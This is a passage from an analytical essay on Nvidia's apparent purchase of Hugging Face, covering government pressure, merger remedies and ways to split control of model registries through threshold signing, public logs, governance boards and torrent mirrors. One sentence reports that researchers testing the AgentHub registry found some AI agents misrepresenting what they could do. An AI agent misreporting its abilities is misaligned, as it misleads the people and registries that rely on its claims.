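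The US government could order Hugging Face to remove such models even without the sale, since Hugging Face is already an American company. But the sale would give its owner far more to lose. Nvidia needs American export licences to sell its advanced chips in some countries, so an official who wanted a model removed could hint at trouble with the licences. Apple gave in to this kind of pressure in the ICEBlock case without a court order.

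Nvidia seems to take the risk of new restrictions seriously. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that the company warned investors about possible government limits on open-source AI and on models from China. Nvidia has good reason to resist such limits, because fewer open models would mean fewer customers for its chips. In July, Huang shared an open letter signed by more than 20 organisations in favour of open weights. Nvidia can lobby in Washington much more effectively than a company with $150 million in revenue.

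A ban on Chinese models would affect more than the 41%. Many developers outside China start from a Chinese model and train it further, so officials would have to decide whether a German company's version of Alibaba's Qwen counts as Chinese. Users in Brazil or India, who have no vote in American elections, would lose access too.

GitHub, for example, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019, the year after Microsoft bought it, to comply with American sanctions. Programmers there lost access to their private repositories, some without warning. GitHub didn't obtain an American licence to restore full service in Iran until January 2021. Microsoft's ownership didn't cause the restrictions, since GitHub was already an American company before the sale.

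China also controls access, and people on the mainland have generally needed special tools to open Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese companies still publish there to reach users abroad, and many also upload to ModelScope, a hub started by Alibaba. A model on both hubs would remain available on one if the American or Chinese government restricted the other. Few American hobbyists upload to ModelScope, so most of their work lacks that protection.

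### How hard Hugging Face would be to replace

The 41% figure describes what people download from Hugging Face. We can't use it to work out the hub's share of the world's model traffic, because each hub counts its own downloads and no reliable total seems to exist. The count of three million models may also overstate how much people depend on the hub. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found in 2024 that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of the downloads. If that still holds, about 30,000 models account for nearly all the downloads.

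Another hub could store that many models. Alibaba counted more than 70,000 models and 16 million users on ModelScope in mid-2025. Popular models would be easy to find elsewhere, but a medical model for a rare language may have only fifty users, who may have no other source for it.

| Alternative | What it could replace | What users would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Many popular models, especially Chinese ones | Many models by individuals abroad, and a host outside China's control |
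| Ollama | Compressed models for personal computers | Most original weights and datasets |
| Catalogues from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Well-known models for businesses | Most amateur models, and independence from a big cloud company |

Some of these alternatives also depend on Hugging Face. Ollama can download models directly from it, and cloud operators took some of the models in their catalogues from it. These alternatives give customers a real choice of where to run a model, but less protection if the original source disappears.

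Some software makes it easier to switch hubs. vLLM, for example, can fetch models from ModelScope after a user changes one setting. But Hugging Face's own loading function downloads from Hugging Face by default, and thousands of tutorials and programs contain names such as facebook/bart-large-xsum, which another hub could assign to somebody else. To move its work safely, a company would have to check every name and file, even if each download took only seconds.

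Delangue told reporters that users who disliked what Nvidia did could copy Hugging Face's open-source code and start again. SiliconANGLE calls that threat stronger than any promise. The threat is credible for the loading library, which anyone can copy overnight. But the website that runs the hub is not open source, and a copy of the library would not include the accounts, download histories or storage. Those who left RubyGems.org for gem.coop had much the same problem, and a rival to Hugging Face would need far more storage than they did.

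### Microsoft's record with GitHub

When Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018, it promised, much as Huang did, that GitHub would run independently and that programmers could keep using any language, operating system or cloud. The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions, reasoning that Microsoft had little incentive to make GitHub less open because programmers could move to another site.

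Microsoft has kept its most visible promises about GitHub. People can still use GitHub to build software for Amazon's or Google's cloud. GitHub made private repositories free for small teams in 2019 and bought npm in 2020. It had about 28 million users when Microsoft bought it and more than 180 million by late 2025. Programmers did not leave in large numbers, which suggests that most were satisfied or found leaving too much trouble.

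GitHub's independence lasted about seven years. In August 2025 its chief executive announced his departure, and Microsoft moved the company into its AI division. Microsoft did not appoint a successor, so GitHub no longer had a leader whose only job was to run it. GitHub stayed open to rivals, but some projects left, including the programming language Zig, which moved to the nonprofit host Codeberg that November.

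The most important change at GitHub came in 2021, when it introduced Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model trained on public code, much of it from GitHub. Few people had discussed this possibility in 2018, when Microsoft bought the company. Several programmers sued in 2022, arguing that Copilot ignored the terms of their licences, and a judge dismissed most of their claims. Whether or not this use was legal, Microsoft had found a very valuable use for the code people stored on GitHub. Nvidia could likewise find a use for Hugging Face's data that nobody has thought to forbid.

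Nvidia may also have a stronger motive than Microsoft did. Microsoft competed with some of GitHub's users, but its cloud business was smaller than Amazon's, and it needed programmers' goodwill. Nvidia already leads the market for AI chips, and Hugging Face could help it keep that lead as rivals catch up. This makes the Commission's 2018 reasoning less reassuring.

### Nvidia's money and its promises

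Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. Other investors might have demanded that the company charge users more before they put in much more money. Hugging Face has to store, deliver and scan millions of large files and investigate complaints, mostly for people who pay nothing. Delangue wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million "in the next few years", which would add to these costs.

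With more money, Hugging Face could fix some of the faults that attackers and abusers have exploited. It could pay people to check suspicious models, put filters on public image editors and monitor its servers at weekends. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the deal could bring more security resources, greater reliability and better tools for evaluating models. These expectations are sensible, but Nvidia has not committed to a budget or a staffing level. Money alone won't be enough, since npm was slower than PyPI to require two-factor authentication despite having a wealthy owner.

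Hugging Face could also have raised money without selling itself to one company. Several chip and cloud businesses benefit from the hub, and each could have taken a small stake or paid for part of the storage. That would have been harder to arrange, and the rivals might have struggled to agree on decisions. Still, Nvidia and Google, which compete in AI chips, both invested in the 2023 funding round, so a shared arrangement was conceivable.

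Huang has clearly promised that developers won't need Nvidia's chips. His promises don't cover how Hugging Face will rank models, who can see its usage data, what it will charge rival clouds, or how long the promises will last. Nvidia could keep them all and still make every small change in the bank example.

It is also unclear who could enforce Nvidia's promises to keep the hub neutral. Users have no contract with Nvidia that covers them, and the shareholders who negotiated the sale will have little reason to enforce them once they have been paid. American regulators can act against a company that deceives consumers, but Nvidia could say that its plans had changed. A promise is much easier to enforce if Nvidia makes it to a competition authority as a condition of approval. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking such a commitment.

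Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, shows that enforcement can get complicated too. Conditions on a deal can protect customers, but they also give governments something to bargain with. China approved the purchase in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's competition law in connection with those conditions. By then, American export controls had barred Nvidia from selling some of its best chips in China, and the two governments were in a trade dispute.

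### What competition authorities could require

Authorities could impose **access duties** requiring Hugging Face to treat rival chips, clouds and models on the same terms as Nvidia's. An independent monitor could run identical searches from test accounts, compare prices and measure how long Hugging Face takes to support a new AMD chip. Ranking would be the hardest part to police. A model may come first because people like it, because Nvidia paid to make it run faster, or because someone changed the ranking formula. Hugging Face would need to record each change to the formula and the reason for it.

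**Data separation** would keep records of who downloads what away from Nvidia's sales, chip and model teams. Amazon made a similar promise to the European Commission in 2022, when it said it would not use sellers' private data to compete with them. An auditor could check who had opened the records. But the $1 billion in shares is meant to keep Hugging Face's staff at Nvidia for the long term, and those who move to another team will remember what they have seen. Hugging Face could make this knowledge less valuable by publishing more download statistics without naming customers.

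**Portability** would let a publisher leave with its files, name and download history. Hugging Face would have to link from the old page to the new one for a few years and make its loading library work as easily with other hubs as with its own. Names tied to web domains, as in the MCP Registry, could stay the same on every hub. Portability would also help in an outage or after a political order, when the other remedies mostly would not. Its weakness is that publishers would have to make the effort to use it.

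An independent board could control ranking, removals and access to data. Nvidia should not be able to appoint most of its members or dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. The board would also need its own staff and the right to inspect the systems, since the RubyGems dispute showed that formal authority means little without administrator access. Nvidia would still provide the funding, so the agreement should set a minimum budget for several years.

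The strongest remedy is to block the deal. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals used, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. Like Arm, Hugging Face supplies competing companies, but it doesn't make an essential component. The Justice Department also lost its last big case against a merger between a supplier and a distributor, AT&T's purchase of Time Warner. The department would need good evidence that Nvidia could and would use the hub to hurt competitors.

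Blocking the purchase would prevent Nvidia from misusing Hugging Face's rankings and data, but the hub would still be an American company with too little money for its importance. The authorities could reasonably allow the deal if, before closing, Nvidia accepted conditions on data separation, equal treatment and portability, overseen by a monitor it could not dismiss. If Nvidia refused to make its existing public promises binding, the authorities would have good reason to go to court.

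## Proposals for dividing control of a registry

Merger conditions would leave Nvidia in charge of Hugging Face, with a monitor watching it. Other proposals would divide an operator's powers among several people or organisations, so that no single one could misuse the registry alone or lose control of all of it to a thief. Programmers have worked longest on dividing the power to vouch for files.

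### Signing with several keys

A registry can sign its files with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that a file came from the registry and hasn't changed since. But a thief who copies the private key can sign malware, and if the registry switches keys, users need some way to tell the new key from an attacker's.

The Update Framework (TUF), which began as research at New York University, deals with both problems by giving different jobs to different keys. Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2013), in *PEP 458*, proposed it for PyPI. TUF has four main roles, each of which signs its own small file:

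- Root lists the keys that every role may use.
- Targets lists the available packages and their fingerprints, or passes that job to other keys.
- Snapshot gives the latest version of each list.
- Timestamp says which snapshot is current, and under the PyPI proposal it expires after a day.

Python's installer, pip, would come with a copy of the root file. To install a package, pip would fetch the timestamp and the snapshot, look up the package's fingerprint and compare it with the download. This check would prevent a malicious mirror from altering the package. The mirror also could not keep serving last month's insecure version for long, because the old timestamp would expire.

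The root role uses threshold signing, so a change is valid only if at least k of n key holders sign it. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommended that the Python Software Foundation's board choose the holders, who would keep their keys off PyPI's servers. If a thief stole one key, the other holders could sign a new root file without it, and pip would accept it because it already had their public keys.

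Key holders can't approve every package, though. Publishers uploaded more than 3.9 million files in 2025, about seven a minute (PyPI, 2025). PyPI would therefore sign packages automatically with a key on its own systems, and anyone who took over those systems could sign malware with it. The root holders could help PyPI recover afterwards, but they couldn't stop the attack. A companion proposal, PEP 480, would let developers sign their own packages. That would protect users from an intruder at PyPI, but thousands of developers would have to look after keys.

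The automatic key lets staff withdraw a package in an emergency without waiting for anybody. PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours in 2025 and 92% within a day. It would surely have been slower if three volunteers had needed to approve each removal. Requiring several signatures makes more sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as replacing the registry's keys or giving a popular package's name to somebody else.

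### Three keys out of five

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, built its system on TUF. It planned to broadcast its first key ceremony live in June 2021, with five people creating keys on small hardware devices. A majority of them would then have to sign any change, according to Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root*.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each key, and that stealing one doesn't make it easier to steal another. If p is that chance, the probability of getting at least three of the five is

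10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is about 0.12% when p is 0.05. The same formula gives the risk that the holders can't sign when they need to. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, at least three will be unreachable about 0.9% of the time, leaving too few.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
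| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The figures that make three of five look like a good compromise are too optimistic if the key holders have something in common. Two of Sigstore's first five holders worked for the software company Red Hat, and the others worked for Google, New York University and Purdue University. If there is also a 2% chance that an attacker breaks into the shared employer and gets both keys, the overall risk more than triples, to about 0.4%, because the attacker then needs only one of the other three keys. A government could also get both keys by putting pressure on the employer.

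Shared software can expose every key holder to the same attack. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker corrupts the program all five holders use, so that they sign something they didn't mean to approve, the risk of a bad signature is at least 1% however carefully they guard their keys. Sigstore's key holders share a tool called tuf-on-ci, and *Rewriting Root-Signing* (Kukkonen, 2024) describes the project's move to it for root signing. This may well be the right choice, since one tool is easier to inspect than five, but appointing more key holders wouldn't reduce the risk from sharing it.

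Holders can also become unreachable together. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, protects the top level of that system with a similar arrangement, which needs three of the seven key holders assigned to a site. By April 2020 the pandemic had stopped most of the holders from travelling, so some of them mailed their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff. That kept the system running, but it relied on the staff whose power the arrangement was supposed to limit.

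The equipment for these proposals is cheap, but they mainly require people's time. Sigstore planned to meet every four months and replace its key holders after about a year and a half on average. RSTUF's *Signing Keys*, the documentation for a program that runs TUF, says that all the root key holders must take part in the first ceremony, even if three are enough to act later. An organisation can also adopt TUF without dividing control. A Thomson Reuters repository (2026) needs one root signature, which only one person can give.

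### A public log of changes

Some of a registry operator's powers are hard to divide, but their misuse can easily be detected. An append-only log is a public list that an operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. After each addition, the operator calculates a fingerprint that depends on every entry so far, and signs it. Anyone who saved an earlier fingerprint can check that the current log still contains all the old entries. If the operator has deleted one, the check fails and the old signature proves the deletion.

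Browser makers have used such logs for years to watch the companies that issue certificates for websites. In 2015 Google, which was monitoring the logs, found in one that Symantec had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. The log hadn't prevented the mistake. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go unnoticed if no outsiders monitor its logs.

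A registry could publish a signed log of every removal, change of ownership and change to its ranking formula. Outsiders with copies of the log would still have that record if the operators closed public access to it, as ClawHub's operators did with their Git history during Xiong and Zhang's study.

However, the operator would still write the entries. Apple could have logged that it removed ICEBlock for breaching guideline 1.1.1, without mentioning the attorney general's demand. The operator could also show one version of the log to a journalist and another to everyone else, so outsiders need to compare the fingerprints they receive.

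A permanent log can also hurt people. If a hub removes a sexual AI model named after a real woman, a log that records the model's name will keep connecting her with it. The hub could leave out the name and record the file's fingerprint, the date, the reason and the kind of body that asked for removal.

A log takes little storage and doesn't delay an emergency removal, because staff can act immediately while the system records what they do. The operator keeps all its powers but can't use them in secret.

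### What PyPI adopted and what stalled

PyPI has made progress on recording where and how packages are built. In November 2024 it began accepting attestations, which are signed statements of this information, and publishers had already supplied more than 20,000 when PyPI (2024) announced the feature. In 2025, 17% of uploads included one. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that publishers who already used trusted publishing probably wouldn't have to change anything, which must have helped adoption.

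Neither pip nor uv, a popular alternative, checks attestations when it installs a package, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. In *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a forum discussion, a developer who hopes to add checks to uv says the biggest obstacle is the lack of stable Sigstore software in Rust, the language uv is written in. An installer also couldn't simply refuse packages without attestations, because 83% of uploads lack them.

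It could instead warn users when a package that normally has an attestation arrives without one. Developers can already do this by hand if their lock file records who published each package. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that such a record would have alerted people to a hijacked project whose malicious releases went straight to PyPI. The record would not have helped with keyv, because the attacker there used the project's own release process.

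TUF has been much harder to adopt at PyPI. Kuppusamy and colleagues proposed it in 2013. The project shelved the proposal in early 2019 for lack of money, then revived it when the Python Software Foundation found funding. Changing PyPI's own code was a bigger problem than the extra data, which Kuppusamy and colleagues estimated would add only 5–9% to regular users' downloads per package. De Araujo, Lock and Pühringer halved the necessary changes but still judged them drastic, because PyPI's maintainers would have to review them and then maintain them for years.

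Most of the work moved into a separate program, Repository Service for TUF (RSTUF), which PyPI could call when it needed a signature. RSTUF has since reached version 1.0.0. But in May 2025, more than eleven years after the proposal was made, PyPI still hadn't implemented it, according to Open Source Security's *RSTUF with Kairo de Araujo* (2025). PyPI had too few people to take on a complicated system that mostly guards against rare disasters while malware reports arrived every day. Few people objected to the idea of dividing the keys.

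### Who makes the decisions

Someone has to decide whether a hub should carry an abliterated model, because the answer cannot be determined from keys or logs. Several organisations could share the decision or at least write the rules for it.

ICANN is the longest-running example of divided control on the internet. Organisations that hand out internet addresses, domain-name businesses, representatives of ordinary users and others choose its board between them. Governments advise the board but have no vote on it. Since 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight, these groups have been able to act together to remove directors or reject a budget.

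The arrangement has stopped a sale that many users opposed. In 2019 the nonprofit Internet Society agreed to sell the operator of .org addresses to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. Charities that used .org protested, California's attorney general intervened, and ICANN's board refused its consent in April 2020. ICANN could refuse because its contract with the operator covered changes of control, while Hugging Face's users have no such contract.

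ICANN can also resist a government. When Ukraine asked it to cut off Russia's .ru domain in 2022, it refused within days and said its job was to keep the system working for everyone. Its bylaws bar it from regulating what people put on their websites, which makes such a refusal much easier, but a model hub can't avoid judging content as easily.

ICANN can be very slow when its members disagree. Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012, South American governments objected, and the company didn't get approval until 2019. A registry couldn't fight malware at that pace. ICANN also spends roughly $150 million a year, about as much as Hugging Face takes in, and gets most of it from fees on domain names, which a free registry wouldn't have. ICANN's staff still run its daily operations, and it remains under American law because it is a California nonprofit.

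A similar board for a model hub would be better suited to slow decisions, such as who may own a name, how ranking should work and whether to sell the hub. Staff would remove malware at once and report to the board afterwards.

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (2024), which the OpenSSF developed with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, offers a much cheaper option. It divides a registry's security into authentication, authorisation, general capabilities and command-line tools, and sets out maturity levels for each. Supporting two-factor authentication, for example, is a basic step, while requiring it of every publisher is an advanced one. Funders and users can measure an operator against these levels. But the principles are voluntary and were written for ordinary packages. They also cover only security features, so an operator could meet them all and still rank its owner's products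 first.

A publicly funded registry would remove the owner's commercial motive. Zenodo, an archive of research data and software, comes fairly close to this. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has run it since 2013 with EU support. More than twenty countries fund CERN, so no single government could easily close the archive. But Zenodo's standard limit has been 50 GB per entry, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent Chinese model, takes up 765 GB.

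Delivering files to users would cost more than storing them. PyPI transferred 1.92 exabytes of data in 2025. At one cent per gigabyte that would come to about $19 million, but the company Fastly donates the service. A public model hub would have to carry far larger files, and a government that paid for this might also want a say in which files the hub carried. Public money can also run out suddenly. In April 2025 the US contract for the CVE programme, which gives known software flaws their standard numbers, was within a day of lapsing when officials extended it. Several funders with contracts that end in different years would reduce the risk of a sudden loss of funding. A public registry could remove malware as quickly as a private one, but only if its budget paid for staff at weekends.

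The most detailed proposal for AI agents comes from Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) in *AgentHub*. They built a prototype registry in which each agent has a machine-readable list of its abilities and permissions, with evidence attached. A version can be active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and an append-only log records the time and reason for every change. Searches take these states into account, and the registry won't supply a revoked version to a program that requests the agent by name. In an emergency, one log entry could therefore stop new uses everywhere, provided mirrors copied it quickly.

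AgentHub is much vaguer about who may make that entry. Pautsch and colleagues suggest community boards for disputes and a comparison of central and federated control, but leave both for later research. So far they have tested only search, with eight agents and 24 queries, and not how the registry would handle a contested removal. A text search put the right agent first 83% of the time. Interviewing the leading candidates lowered that to about 74% and took over a minute and a half per query. The researchers also noticed that some agents misrepresented what they could do.

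A registry needs people to apply its rules, whichever body sets them. PyPI received more than 500 requests in 2025 about who should have a project's name, and its support staff cut the wait for a first look from nine months to under a week. A board would probably have done little to shorten that wait unless it had also found the money for staff.

### Mirrors and torrents

Copying a registry weakens its operator's control without requiring an agreement on how to divide that control. Anyone can already copy the MCP Registry's listings and rank them differently in a subregistry. A mirror that also copies the files protects users if the original disappears, and with signatures like TUF's, users wouldn't have to trust whoever runs the mirror.

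A conventional mirror still needs an organisation to pay for its servers. BitTorrent spreads the load among users. It cuts a file into pieces with known fingerprints, and people who have some of the pieces send them to people who don't. A person who shares a complete copy is called a seeder. A torrent with no seeders may still be listed in a catalogue, but users usually can't download the complete file.

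Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, the home page of a site that offers Hugging Face models as torrents, advertises more than 669,000 "eligible" models, about a fifth of all those on Hugging Face. But of nine trending models on the page, eight had between one and nine seeders, and the ninth showed none. Three had exactly one, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Other pictures on the page show 1,240 and 1,800 seeders, but these seem to be illustrations. The site gives no total for the models that people are actually sharing, and less popular models probably have fewer seeders than the trending nine.

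If each seeder has a 30% chance of disappearing within a year, a model with seven seeders has about a 0.02% chance of losing them all. As with the signing keys, that assumes they don't all disappear for the same reason. Pirate Face's torrents can also download straight from Hugging Face, so a model may seem well supplied until Hugging Face removes it. Another torrent catalogue, llama.garden, has a button for reporting that a model has no seeders.

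LibreAGI tries to keep rare models available by rewarding people who share them. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, describes a members-only site where users earn credit for sharing, at four times the normal rate if theirs is the only copy. On 30 November 2026 its public catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Park confirmed that the fingerprints in the catalogue matched the files on Hugging Face but couldn't check how many members were sharing them. All 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day, so LibreAGI had not yet saved any models from deletion.

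Both sites leave some power with their operators. LibreAGI's staff, who don't identify themselves on the site, approve each model and decide who can join. The site signs its catalogue, but users get the public key from the same site, so an attacker who took it over could replace both the catalogue and the key. Pirate Face accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face. Neither site would be much use to a publisher that Hugging Face had refused from the start.

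Torrents spread out the operator's power to see who downloads what, which keys, logs and boards hardly affect. No single company needs to keep that record. But people who share a torrent can generally see one another's internet addresses, so a bank that didn't want Nvidia to know its plans might not like torrents any better.

Of LibreAGI's 33 entries, 23 were abliterated models. This fits its stated aim of saving the models most likely to disappear, because hubs often have reason to remove abliterated models. A file with a matching fingerprint can still be unsafe, because if Hugging Face served a poisoned file when somebody copied it, the copy will match. LibreAGI does label files that can run code when they load.

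Running a torrent catalogue costs its operator little, since members supply the disks and the bandwidth. Members may also face legal risk, because anyone who seeds an unlawful model is distributing it. In an emergency the operator can delete an entry in seconds, but people who have the file can go on sharing it. LibreAGI publishes the technical details that another site would need to restart its torrents if the site closed. This would keep a useful medical model available after a hub went bankrupt, but also a tool for digitally undressing women after hubs tried to remove it.
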